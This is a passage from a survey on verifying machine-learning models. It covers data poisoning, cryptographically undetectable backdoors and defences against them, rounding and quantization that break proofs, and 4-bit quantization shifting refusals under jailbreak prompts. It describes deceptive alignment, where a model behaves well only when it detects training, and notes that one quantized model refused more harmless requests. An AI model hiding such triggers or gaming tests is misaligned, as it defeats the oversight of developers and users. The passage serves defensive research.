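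Smoothing is easier to apply when a language model's input consists of measurements. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) adds noise to features of network traffic before a language model decides whether the traffic is an attack. In every test, the voted classifier resisted a larger share of simulated attacks than its certificate guaranteed, by up to 30 percentage points. But those attacks were designed against a different model, so stronger ones may exist.

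### Screening the data instead

A more common defence, which needs fewer resources, is to screen the training data and remove anything that looks harmful. This can catch a lot, but it gives no certificate, because no theorem connects passing the screen with how the trained model will behave.

Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned, meaning that it acts against its developers' intentions. The screen resembled those that Anthropic uses in production, where screening is one of several defences. The affected model was a small research model that nobody deployed.

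*Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that poisoned data with little effect on their own can become harmful when mixed with clean data. The experiments used small models and purpose-built data sets, so it is unclear how often this happens in practice. But it means that a developer can't always judge a batch of data in isolation, whether by inspecting it or even by training a model on it.

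Neither finding affects the theorem about partitioned training, which already assumes that a single bad example gives the attacker full control of a model's vote. The theorem holds however harmless the example looks and however it interacts with the other data in its part. But it does require a limit on the number of bad examples, and a screen that misses some of them can't establish one. A developer would need other evidence for that limit, such as records of who contributed which data. If harmful examples are spread through a large share of the parts, most of the models may learn the same behaviour, which would then win the vote.

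## Undetectable backdoors: limits on what inspecting weights can show

Partitioned training protects an honest trainer against bad data. If the trainer is dishonest, the client can examine only the finished model, and for some kinds of model no practical examination can reveal a hidden backdoor.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that hires a company to train a classifier for loan applications. The classifier does well when the bank tests it on held-out applications. But the company has kept a secret key, which it can use to get any application approved by changing it slightly, for instance in the last digits of the requested amount. The company could sell this service to applicants. The bank's tests don't expose the backdoor because applications with the right changes almost never occur by chance.

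### What "undetectable" means

The definition compares two training algorithms. The honest one, which the client asked for, returns a classifier h. The dishonest one returns a classifier h̃ and a key. Anyone with the key can turn an input x into a nearby input x′ that h̃ puts in the other class. The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient test A gives nearly the same results on both:

|Pr[A(h) = 1] − Pr[A(h̃) = 1]| is negligible.

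Here "efficient" means the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of a security parameter n, and "negligible" means the difference shrinks faster than 1 over any fixed power of n. In the black-box version, the test can only send inputs to the model and receive its outputs. In the white-box version, the test also receives a full description of the model, including all its weights.

A backdoor is therefore undetectable only relative to a particular honest training algorithm. The definition also implies that the backdoored model h̃ is about as accurate as the honestly trained model h, since otherwise an efficient test could tell them apart by measuring their accuracy.

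### Testers who can only query the model

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a trainer can backdoor any classifier in a way that black-box testers cannot detect. They assume only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most of modern cryptography also needs this assumption.

The idea comes from digital signatures. Anyone can check a signature on a message, but only the holder of a secret key can produce one. The backdoored classifier behaves exactly like the original unless the input carries the equivalent of a valid signature. A tester can try as many inputs as time allows but would have to forge a signature to see any difference. The proof is a reduction, like those cryptographers use for encryption schemes. It shows that any efficient method for finding a difference could be converted into an efficient method for forging signatures.

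An applicant who has bought several adjusted applications can't work out how to adjust another, just as someone who has collected signed letters can't sign a new one. A tester who reads the weights may well notice the part of the network that checks for signatures, but still can't find an input that triggers it.

### Testers who have the weights and the training data

The white-box result is stronger but covers much less. It concerns Random Fourier Features, a method for training networks with one hidden layer. Each hidden neuron computes the cosine of a randomly weighted sum of the inputs plus a random shift. The random weights come from a Gaussian distribution, and training sets only the weights of the output layer.

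The dishonest trainer follows this method exactly, on the client's own data, but replaces the random numbers with ones that contain a secret pattern and look like ordinary noise to anyone else. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no efficient test can tell the resulting network from an honestly trained one, even if the tester has all the weights and the training data. The proof assumes that at least one of two lattice problems has no efficient solution in the worst case, even on a quantum computer. One is estimating the length of a lattice's shortest vector, and the other is finding a full set of short independent vectors. Similar assumptions underlie much of post-quantum cryptography. The researchers also give a version for random ReLU networks with one hidden layer, which assumes instead that a statistical problem called sparse PCA is hard.

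This result also limits verifiers. Suppose a fast, sound verifier could prove, for a noticeable fraction of honest networks of this kind, that no input change as small as the backdoor's alters the network's output. That statement is false for a backdoored network, so the verifier would never prove it for one. Its results would distinguish the two kinds of network, which the theorem rules out. A fast, sound verifier must therefore return "don't know" on practically all the honest networks.

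By the same argument, such backdoors can't exist where a network has been proved robust. α,β-CROWN can prove that a network trained with MTL-IBP is robust to changes up to a set size on many test images. If a dishonest trainer added a backdoor that worked on every image with changes within that size, those proofs would fail and the client would notice. The trainer could still try to hide a backdoor that needs larger changes.

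The white-box backdoor uses the same adjustment for every input, so anyone who sees one application before and after adjustment can subtract one from the other and get the key. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) points out a deeper problem, which it credits to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn. An attacker without the key can efficiently find adjustments that work even better than the backdoor's, so the backdoor gives the trainer little advantage over other attackers. Honestly trained networks of this kind must have the same weakness, because otherwise the attacker's search would distinguish them from backdoored ones.

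The client can also prevent the trainer from choosing the random numbers, either by supplying them or by having several parties generate them together. The trainer would then have to prove that the training run used them, as in the zero-knowledge proofs of training described earlier. Goldwasser and colleagues note that this works if the trainer supplies only computing power. It's much harder if the client also relies on the trainer's expertise, because then the client has no prescribed algorithm to check the training against.

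### Deeper networks

In *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024), Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues extend white-box undetectability to deep networks using obfuscation, which rewrites a program so that it behaves the same but its code is very hard to understand. They use a strong form called indistinguishability obfuscation, which ensures that nobody can efficiently tell apart the obfuscated versions of two programs that behave identically. Their theorem covers any training method, provided that honest companies also obfuscate their models before release, perhaps to protect trade secrets. They extend the idea to language models by assuming a way to hide messages in ordinary text. They call their constructions purely theoretical, and companies don't release models obfuscated in this way.

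Bogdanov and colleagues avoid obfuscation but restrict the network in three ways:

- The first layer multiplies the n input numbers by random Gaussian weights to get a shorter list of m numbers, and training never changes these weights.
- The remaining layers can neither greatly magnify nor greatly shrink the difference between two inputs.
- The inputs are whole numbers in a limited range, like the brightness levels of an image.

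Their backdoor also works differently, letting the trainer alter any input noticeably while barely changing the output, rather than change the answer with a small adjustment. In a demonstration with pictures of clothing, altering a picture of an ankle boot changed the network's output much less than substituting a picture of another boot did. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, the trainer's advantage over everyone else grows roughly as 2^(n/m).

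This backdoor is undetectable even to a tester with unlimited computing power. The probability distributions of honest and backdoored weights differ by at most about √(m/n), apart from logarithmic factors, where n is the length of the first layer's input and m is the length of its output. This difference limits how well any test can tell the two kinds of weights apart. If the first layer shortens its input 10,000-fold, the bound is around 1 per cent, ignoring the logarithmic factors.

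Even with unlimited computing power, a tester could not expose the backdoor by searching all pairs of inputs for two that the network barely distinguishes. Every network of this kind contains such pairs, including honestly trained ones, and a backdoored network differs only in that somebody knows how to produce them. The network's behaviour doesn't depend on that knowledge, so inspecting the weights can't show whether the trainer has it.

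### When a defender can win

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, give the defender an easier task. The defender doesn't have to decide whether a model contains a backdoor, only whether the input it has just received triggers one. They define a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from a known class of functions.
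2. Chance picks the trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses another function f* from the class that gives a different answer on x* but differs from f on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, and has to say which.

Chance picks the trigger because an attacker who could choose it could make the two cases look alike, and no defence would be possible.

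If the defender has unlimited computing power, the outcome depends on the VC dimension of the class, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. The VC dimension also determines how many examples a learner needs. The defender can win almost every time when ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension, but not otherwise. To win, the defender labels a few random inputs with the suspect function, learns a new function from them, and checks whether the two functions agree on the input in question. A small enough sample will probably miss the inputs that the attacker changed. The defender repeats the test with new samples and takes a majority vote, much as Levine and Feizi do with partitioned training data.

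A defender with limited computing time can still efficiently protect any class of functions that an algorithm can efficiently learn. The reverse is false, though Christiano and colleagues could show this only with an artificial class. They also prove that if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, no efficient defence works for all circuits of moderate size. Because neural networks can imitate such circuits, the same result holds for them.

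For decision trees, a defence can take much less computation than learning. A decision tree checks one bit of the input at a time until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. If the inputs are uniformly random, a leaf reached after d checks receives a share 2⁻ᵈ of them. In a tree with at most 1,000 leaves, the probability that a random input needs more than 20 checks is therefore at most 1,000 × 2⁻²¹, or about 0.05 per cent, so the original tree almost certainly answers the random trigger within 20.

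Suppose that the backdoored tree also checks at most 20 bits of the trigger. Together, the two trees have checked at most 40 bits, and they disagree on every input that shares those bits with the trigger, which is at least one input in 2⁴⁰. This is impossible if the attacker may change the answer on only one input in 2⁴¹, so the backdoored tree must check more than 20 bits of the trigger. The defender can therefore run the tree once on the input and raise the alarm if it checks more than 20 bits. Christiano and colleagues call defences that rely on how a model reaches its answer "mechanistic" and say that too few examples exist.

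### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes procedures that remove any backdoor a model might have without looking for one. It compares them to washing your hands without first checking for germs, an analogy that comes from Or Zamir.

The simplest case is a task whose correct answers lie close to a linear function. Suppose the correct answer for a single input number x is 3x + 1, and the trainer has corrupted the model near x = 2. To find the answer for 2 without querying the model there, the user queries it at two random points, say 5 and 8, and gets 16 and 25. The straight line through these answers gives 7 at x = 2, regardless of the model's output there. The result may be wrong if one of the random points is also corrupted, so the user repeats the procedure and takes the median.

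The procedure picks two random points on a line through the input in question, so that each point, taken by itself, is uniformly distributed over the whole region of possible inputs. The attacker can't corrupt many such points without making the model visibly inaccurate. The method needs no labelled examples, and the number of queries doesn't grow with n, the number of values in each input. Learning a linear function from scratch, by comparison, takes a number of examples proportional to n. However, to guarantee answers within δ of the clean ones, this version needs a model accurate to within δ/(20n) on most inputs.

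For some other tasks, including those that a shallow decision tree can solve, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues can produce an entire clean model. They use the suspect model only to identify which patterns in the input matter, then measure the strength of each pattern on new data. The attacker can't influence which patterns are identified without making the suspect model inaccurate.

These proofs hold even if the trainer is dishonest. They assume only that the model is accurate on average, which the user can test, and that the task has the required mathematical form. Nobody has shown that recognising animals or answering questions has this form, so the guarantees don't extend to image classifiers or chatbots.

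Randomized smoothing doesn't fill this gap. Its theorem holds for every classifier but guarantees only that the vote stays the same near an input. A dishonest trainer can corrupt the classifier's outputs throughout the neighbourhood of a chosen input, and the vote will then be reliably wrong. Smoothing does remove backdoors that rely on adjustments much smaller than the noise, but a trainer who knows the noise level can design a backdoor that uses larger ones.

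### No method works for every program

Older theorems limit verification even without tampering. By Rice's theorem (1953), no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has a given property, if the property concerns what programs compute and some programs have it while others lack it.

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with a program that checks the even numbers from 4 upward and performs a forbidden action if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. This program is safe exactly if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which is an open problem. In general, a program that runs some computation and then does something forbidden is safe exactly if the computation never ends, and Turing proved that no algorithm can decide this for every computation. Running a program for long enough will reveal any forbidden action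 it takes, but the fact that it hasn't taken one so far doesn't prove that it never will.

A ReLU network of fixed size always stops after the same number of operations, so Rice's theorem doesn't apply to it. Bollig showed that an algorithm can in principle decide a wide range of properties for such networks. The theorem does apply to an idealised software agent that runs in a loop with unlimited time and memory.

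Some transformers that accept inputs of any length fall in between. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (2025) studies a simplified kind in which each attention head reads only the position with the highest score, instead of averaging over all of them. Deciding whether two such transformers always give the same answer is EXPSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem solvable with exponential memory. EXPSPACE-complete problems provably have no efficient algorithm, whereas the hardness of NP-complete problems, like the one for ReLU networks, depends on a widely believed conjecture.

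The difficulty comes from how much behaviour a small transformer can encode. An equivalent finite automaton, a simple machine that reads its input one symbol at a time, can need doubly exponentially more space to describe. With the usual softmax attention and no limit on numerical precision, verification is undecidable, according to a 2026 result that the paper cites. Transformers in actual use have fixed precision and a maximum input length, so they have finitely many possible inputs. An algorithm could in principle check them all, but there are far too many for this to be practical.

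### From "every model" to "this model"

Several recent papers conclude from such theorems that nobody can verify whether an AI system is aligned, meaning that it acts as people intend. *The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) argues that checking a policy's safety is coNP-complete and that safe policies have measure zero, so a randomly chosen policy would almost never be safe. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) combines Rice's theorem with results by Gödel and Trakhtenbrot to argue that no algorithm can certify general AI systems as safe. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) uses such results as part of a broader case against treating alignment as a problem with a permanent solution.

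The theorems show that every method fails on some program, which can differ from method to method. A particular model would be impossible to prove safe only if every method failed on it. That can't happen with a safe network that has finitely many inputs, because a list of every input with its output proves it safe, although the list may be far too long to write down. In practice the proof must be short enough to use, and we can't tell from a worst-case theorem whether an individual network has such a proof, as the aircraft networks showed.

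Großmann acknowledges that these are worst-case results, which leave open whether a restricted system is hard to verify. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that someone can verify one fixed, finite system at one moment, and says the difficulty lies in systems that keep rewriting themselves. Yao assumes that the system can implement any true-or-false function on a large set of inputs and that safety means no catastrophe on any input. The measure-zero argument proves less than it appears to, because the weights with which Bollig's three-neuron network computes the exact maximum also have measure zero, yet Bollig wrote some down.

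Pérez-Acle proves that, for programs with unlimited running time, any correct set of checkable rules that takes n bits to write down fails to approve some safe program of about n bits. The proof uses a program that applies the rules to itself and then acts contrary to the verdict. Such obstructions were not typical in simulations with 2.2 million random programs. A gatekeeper also needs only a checkable list that includes every program it must admit and none it must refuse, not a verdict on every program. Such a list can exist even where a complete one can't.

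The white-box backdoor theorem is more worrying than a worst-case result because it applies to practically all the networks that one training method produces. For these networks, it rules out fast proofs of robustness to input changes as large as those the backdoor uses. So far, theorems of this kind cover only special methods, and none covers language models trained in the usual way.

*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) accepts that no algorithm can verify an arbitrary AI model, but argues that nobody has to use an arbitrary one. Developers can start from a finite set of operations that they have proved to be aligned and combine them into larger systems that are aligned by construction. The paper also proposes that the system should always stop after finitely many steps. The developers of a verified operating-system kernel similarly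 restrict the code they write so that they can prove it correct. Interval-bound training does something comparable for neural networks, but reduces their accuracy.

Requiring a system to stop doesn't make it verifiable if it accepts inputs of any size. Suppose a program takes an even number above 2, checks whether it is the sum of two primes, and does something forbidden if it isn't. This program stops on every input, but proving it safe still means proving Goldbach's conjecture. A safety proof therefore depends mostly on the aligned operations, and nobody has yet shown how to build a capable language model from them. Gumbau Mezquita objects that a guarantee for one system that always stops doesn't extend to whatever that system may turn itself into. This is fair if the system may rewrite itself freely, but developers can forbid such rewriting or require a new proof for every change.

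### A dishonest trainer and an honest mistake

The backdoor theorems assume that someone deliberately hides a backdoor in the model. An honest developer can generate the random numbers used in training properly, so that nobody holds a key to them. The developer also has the training data and can save the weights at every stage. The theorems therefore don't show that an honest developer couldn't find a fault in the model.

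They also don't show that the developer would find it. Christiano and colleagues study backdoors partly as an analogy for deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well when it detects signs that it is in training and badly when those signs are missing. Hilton's imagined model that changes its behaviour in 2032 would be one example. Christiano and colleagues also explain the limits of the analogy. In their game, the trigger is chosen at random, and this restriction on the attacker makes a defence possible. When an honest training run goes wrong, the trigger depends on the architecture and the training data, and it may not resemble a random input. A defence that learns a new function from the suspect one could also fail, because a similar learning process produced the fault.

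More behavioural tests may not help, because a deceptive model that recognised every test would produce the same results as a well-behaved one. According to *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026), a set of behavioural tests can verify a hypothesis about a model's alignment only if no other hypothesis predicts the same results.

The two models would still have different weights. Christiano and colleagues consider it unlikely that ordinary training would produce anything like cryptographic obfuscation, but quite plausible that the weights would be obscure in a looser sense. They suggest that the record of the training run might make up for this. In their proof that circuits have no efficient defence, a defender could easily spot the trigger if they had the original key from which the attacker built the backdoored circuit. An honest developer has the corresponding information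 about a training run, but nobody has proved that it is enough to find a fault.

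## Rounding and quantization: when the network that runs is not the network that was proved

Even an honest developer with a sound verifier may prove a property of a network that no computer runs. Most verifiers treat a network as a function on real numbers, which have unlimited precision. Computers keep a fixed number of digits and round after almost every operation. Companies often round the weights a second time, much more coarsely, to make a model smaller and faster. Either kind of rounding can make the proved property false for the network that runs.

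### Sums that depend on the computer

Most networks use floating-point numbers, which consist of a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent. Single precision (32 bits) keeps 24 significant binary digits, so it can't represent odd integers above 2²⁴ = 16,777,216. When a computer evaluates 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ from left to right in single precision, it rounds 16,777,217 to 16,777,216, and the subtraction then gives 0. Double precision (64 bits) keeps 53 binary digits and gives the correct answer, 1.

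The order of operations can change the result of a floating-point sum. In single precision, working from left to right, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0, while 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1. A neuron may add up thousands of products, in an order that depends on the processor, the software library and the number of inputs processed at once. With parallel processing, the order can change from one run to the next.

Rounding errors are usually tiny, but even a tiny one can break an exact property. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of SoftSign, x/(|x| + 1), which some networks use in place of ReLU. SoftSign never decreases as x increases in exact arithmetic, but in single precision it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to 0.93749994 at x = 15.000003.

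### Inputs that violate a verifier's claim

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, searched for inputs on which rounding makes a robustness claim false. They trained classifiers for handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, and checked them with MIPVerify, a verifier that is sound and complete in theory. They dimmed each image until MIPVerify could only just prove the network robust on it. They then found the permitted change that brought the network closest to a different label, and added tiny random changes until the label flipped.

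They tried this on 32 images from each data set, with five standard implementations of the same type of layer. It worked in 82 of the 320 cases, and at least once with each implementation.

All these images were at the edge of what MIPVerify could prove. CROWN, whose bounds are looser, proved 29 of the 32 original digit images robust but none of the dimmed ones, so its looseness acted as a safety margin. That margin is not enough if an attacker also chooses the network. Jia and Rinard built one for which CROWN's claim was false under all five ways of computing the layer.

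Jia and Rinard reject the remedy of verifying a slightly larger region than the claim requires, for example a distance of 0.1 for a claim about 0.09999. They argue that nothing guarantees the extra distance covers the rounding error, and that an attacker who chooses the weights can magnify the effect of rounding.

### Theoretical and practical soundness

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, distinguish two meanings of "sound". A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds hold for the network in exact arithmetic, even though the verifier itself has to round. It is practically sound if its bounds hold for every output that the deployed program might produce. In the notation used for the aircraft networks, the property "for all x in X, ψ(f(x))" becomes

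for all x in X and all y in r(x, E), ψ(y),

where E is the deployment environment (the hardware, software, number format and order of operations) and r(x, E) is the set of outputs that the program can return there.

A careful verifier accounts for its own rounding by rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up, which makes it sound in theory. But if it evaluates 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 from left to right, it gets exactly 1 and has no rounding to allow for, while a device that computes 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ in single precision gets 0. Szász and colleagues prove that interval bounds cover the device's result if the verifier uses the same order and precision. If the order is unknown or varies, the verifier would need to find the order that gives the most extreme result. Simple rules such as "largest first" don't always find it, and they suspect that the problem is NP-hard.

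To test this, they altered a digit classifier so that its behaviour depended on the environment. One version got 98.11 per cent of test images right in double precision and 0.11 per cent in single precision. Another depended on the order of addition. On the same graphics processor and software, it got 0.11 per cent right when the images arrived one at a time and 98.11 per cent in batches of ten.

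The researchers then ran eight verifiers on the altered networks: MIPVerify, MN-BaB, β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN, DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ and RefineZono. All eight detected the easiest of three order-dependent networks, four detected the second, and none detected the hardest. None detected the dependence on precision either.

The hardest order-dependent network never misbehaved in the eight environments the researchers tried, so missing it matters less in practice. The failure on precision is more serious because anyone can trigger the bad behaviour by switching between two common number formats. This failure also means that a robustness proof rules out a dishonest trainer's backdoors only for the arithmetic the verifier assumes.

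### Verifying the code

The most direct fix is to verify the program that will run. Software verifiers can analyse the exact floating-point behaviour of C code. Manino and colleagues tested eight of them on 912 small C programs, ranging from single functions like SoftSign to whole networks with up to 170,000 weights. They knew the right answer to nearly every problem in advance.

With 15 minutes per problem, the average tool gave a correct answer on 11 per cent and a wrong one on 3 per cent. CBMC gave the most correct answers, 371, but also gave 121 wrong ones. ESBMC gave no wrong answers but solved only 162 problems. The average tool solved 42 per cent of problems on single layers, but only 3 per cent on control networks from the verification competition, which have layers of 64 to 256 neurons. Verifying whole trained networks this way is therefore mostly infeasible, although exact single-precision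 certificates exist for some networks whose weights a language model wrote.

In the same study, Manino and colleagues also tested ordinary networks. They took 208 competition problems for which a verifier had found a counterexample in real arithmetic, and ran the counterexamples on the C versions of the networks. In all but two problems, at least one counterexample still worked. This suggests that rounding rarely changes the verdict when nobody has designed the network to exploit it, though it doesn't show how often a proof in real arithmetic would still hold for the C version.

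*TORCHLEAN* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) addresses a related problem, which is that converting a network between programs can change what it computes. Developers usually define a network in one program, export it to a file and verify a version that another program reconstructs from the file. In TorchLean, a developer defines the network once, in the proof assistant Lean, and uses that definition to run it, train it and prove things about it. The definition can work with real numbers, intervals or an exact model of single precision, which includes the rounding of every operation.

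The exact single-precision model is slow. In one test, it took about 1,212 seconds (20 minutes) to run part of a search for a safe controller that ordinary software ran in 0.015 seconds. TorchLean can also use fast GPU code, but the proof doesn't cover that code, so users have to assume or test that it agrees with the definition.

TorchLean's own bound propagation is also weaker than that of specialised verifiers. On 30 digit-recognition problems in the competition's format, it proved 6, while an external version of CROWN proved 13. The extra results count as proved only once Lean has checked the bounds behind them. Even the 6 proofs relied on the computer's floating-point arithmetic, which Lean's proof checker cannot check.

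### A certifier with a proof of its own

Another approach is to choose a check so simple that people can prove the checking program correct. Let m be the margin, meaning the difference between the highest score and another class's score. Suppose the margin can change by at most L for each unit of distance that the input moves. L is called a Lipschitz constant. If

m > L·ε,

the other class cannot overtake within a distance of ε. To find a valid L, the program multiplies together the most that each layer can stretch a difference. This usually overestimates the true sensitivity, but the program has to calculate L only once per network, and checking an input then takes milliseconds.

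Even such a simple program can contain serious errors. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found several in an earlier certifier. After they rescaled the weights of an ordinary digit classifier without meaningfully changing what it computes, the certifier reported that 98.42 per cent of the 10,000 test images were both correctly classified and robust. They found successful attacks on 8,682 of the images it had reported as robust. To estimate how far each layer can stretch a difference, the certifier also used a method that approaches the answer from below, so L could be too small.

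Tobler and colleagues wrote a new certifier in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and proved that it never certifies an input that isn't robust. It tightens an upper bound on each layer's maximum stretch and uses exact fractions, so its own calculations involve no uncontrolled rounding. The proof assumes a few standard facts about matrices. On a digit classifier trained for this kind of check, the new certifier certified 95.74 per cent of test images at ε = 0.3, compared with 95.76 per cent for the earlier program. Its main drawback is that it is slow. Calculating the constants took 20 minutes for a network that classifies pictures of clothing and hours for a CIFAR-10 network.

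The proof assumes that the network itself runs in exact arithmetic, so a certificate can be false when the network runs in floating point. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, looked for such false certificates. For ordinary trained networks in single precision, Murray found them only at distances of about two millionths or less. At the standard distances, a search found no second image that refuted a test image's certificate.

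The result was different when Murray altered the networks by adding large constants that cancel out in exact arithmetic. The digit classifier's accuracy fell only slightly, from 98.40 to 98.33 per cent, and the certifier still certified 9,549 images. For 24 of those, Murray found another image within the certified distance that the network classified differently. On CIFAR-10, the same method refuted 370 certificates, or 7.9 per cent. The certifier can't distinguish an altered network from an ordinary one because it doesn't account for the network's rounding.

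A larger L would not fix this. Rounding can change the output by a fixed amount however close together two inputs are, so no Lipschitz constant covers it. Murray's solution is to add a separate allowance:

m > L·ε + E,

where E limits the combined effect of rounding on the original input and on any other input within ε. Running the network in double precision before deployment can show that a smaller E is enough. The table gives the percentage of test inputs certified.

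| Data | Exact arithmetic | Single precision | Single precision, after measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 95.74 | 95.50 | 95.65 |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 83.65 | 82.16 | 82.98 |
| EMNIST-ByClass (digits and letters) | 86.17 | 85.01 | 85.66 |
| EMNIST-Balanced (digits and letters) | 77.75 | 74.06 | 76.24 |
| HIGGS (particle physics) | 82.88 | 76.76 | 81.62 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 46.12 | 18.90 | 32.95 |

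On CIFAR-10, where the loss is large, the images contain more numbers than the other images do, and rounding errors grow with the overall size of the input, while the certificate has to cover a smaller change. Network size doesn't explain the loss, since the EMNIST-ByClass network has the same architecture.

Murray's method also calculates the constants for CIFAR-10 in 19.5 seconds, while its predecessor took tens of hours. The only comparable public tool that Murray knows of, ERAN, verified 90 per cent of the MNIST images in its single-precision mode but at most 0.02 per cent on the other four image data sets. Murray proved the theory in Rocq, but the program that implements it is unproved Python. The theory also assumes that each operation rounds to the nearest available number, which some fast software doesn't do.

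Allowing for rounding eliminated no certificates in double precision, but neither tool could certify anything in 16-bit arithmetic. Large language models usually run in formats of 16 bits or fewer.

### Fixed-point arithmetic

A network can avoid the problem of order by using whole numbers. In fixed-point arithmetic, every number is a multiple of some fixed fraction such as 1/16, so the computer stores only the number of sixteenths. Adding whole numbers is exact in any order, provided the total fits in the available space. The computer still rounds after multiplying, but by a simple rule that a verifier can reproduce, so the verifier can analyse the exact calculation that the device performs.

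Modeling a network's arithmetic exactly also makes verification harder. Verifying ReLU networks over real numbers is NP-complete. For networks in fixed-point arithmetic, *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (2020) proves that verification is PSPACE-hard when the specification can refer to individual bits. This means it is at least as hard as every problem that a computer can solve with an amount of memory polynomial in the input size, a class that includes all of NP and probably much more.

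Switching to fixed-point arithmetic also changes the network, because training normally produces floating-point weights, which someone then has to round.

### How quantization can break a property

Quantization stores a network's weights, and often the values passed between its layers, with fewer bits. Differential privacy still holds after quantization, but a property of particular weights may not.

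Take the two neurons from the bound-propagation example, u = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and v = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with both inputs between 0 and 1. Suppose that training has produced the output

0.63u + 0.36v.

This is largest when both inputs are 1, which makes u = 2, v = 0 and the output 1.26. So the property "the output never exceeds 1.3" holds, with a margin of 0.04. Now we round the two output weights:

| Rounded to multiples of | Output | Largest value | Property |
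|---|---|---|---|
| (not rounded) | 0.63u + 0.36v | 1.26 | holds |
| 1/8 | 0.625u + 0.375v | 1.25 | holds |
| 1/4 | 0.75u + 0.25v | 1.5 | fails |
| 1/2 | 0.5u + 0.5v | 1 | holds |

Rounding to quarters breaks the property, but the coarser rounding to halves restores it, because 0.63 happens to round up to 0.75 with quarters and down to 0.5 with halves.

With a wider margin, the property would still have held after rounding. Rounding to quarters changes each weight by at most 1/8, and u + v never exceeds 2, so the output changes by at most 0.25. Any limit on the output that holds with a margin of at least 0.25 therefore still holds after rounding. A verifier can allow for rounding error in a deep network in a similar way, but the allowances add up from layer to layer and may become too large to be useful.

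*How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner, 2020) shows that a network can also lose robustness and then regain it as the number of bits increases. It gives a small network that is robust around a certain input with one or three binary digits after the point, but not with two. All the weights are exact in each version, so the difference comes entirely from rounding the values between layers.

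They also built the first complete verifier for quantized networks that takes every bit into account, and used it on a digit classifier with 890 neurons and 6 to 10 bits per number. The median problem took 3 hours and 41 minutes. Running Reluplex on the original real-number network sometimes gave the wrong answer for the quantized one, and more often with fewer bits. The classifier needed more bits to be acceptably robust than its accuracy alone suggested. In a test on another network, which predicts students' mathematics grades, fewer bits led to a larger gap between the predictions for students who differed only in gender.

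The technique in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* was several orders of magnitude faster than earlier tools on robustness problems. *Verifying Quantized Neural Networks using SMT-Based Model Checking* (2021) found further properties that switched between true and false as the number of bits changed. The paper suggests that these properties were already close to failing, as in the example above.

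### Refusals in 4-bit language models

Nobody has a proof that a chatbot refuses harmful requests, so developers test whether it does, usually at full precision. The copies that people run on phones and laptops usually use only 4 bits per weight, which allows sixteen values within each small group of weights.

*Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) reports that audits of quantized models disagree about how quantization affects safety behaviour. Kharinaev and colleagues (2025) examined 66 quantized models and found that no quantization method was consistently safest. Kadadekar (2026) found that some methods changed refusal rates by up to 57 percentage points, while Q4_K_M, a popular 4-bit format, never changed them by more than 3 points. Some other audits found little change at 4 bits, and others found that models refused more often.

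In November 2026 Kaya tested whether 4-bit rounding affects refusals differently from other disturbances of the same size. Kaya ran two kinds of test on three chat models with 3 to 4 billion weights each. In the first, Kaya supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant reply to each of 562 harmful requests and checked whether the model continued it. In the second, Kaya gave the models 400 jailbreak prompts, which are requests worded to get around a model's refusals. Another language model judged the replies.

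Quantized to 4 bits, Qwen2.5-3B continued harmful replies in 24.2 per cent of cases, up from 18.0. Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8 per cent of jailbreak prompts, down from 45.0, but it also refused more harmless requests written in the same style, so it had not become better at recognising harm. The third model, Qwen3-4B, showed no significant change.

Kaya then made copies with artificial errors of the same size as the rounding errors. In some copies, Kaya shuffled the real errors among nearby weights or replaced them with random noise. In another, Kaya moved every weight by the same amount as quantization had, but in the opposite direction. The table shows the change in harmful or compliant replies, in percentage points.

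| Change to the weights | Qwen2.5-3B, reply already started | Llama-3.2-3B, jailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard 4-bit rounding | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Shuffled or random errors (average of six copies) | +0.4 | −1.1 |
| Rounding errors reversed | −3.0 | +3.7 |
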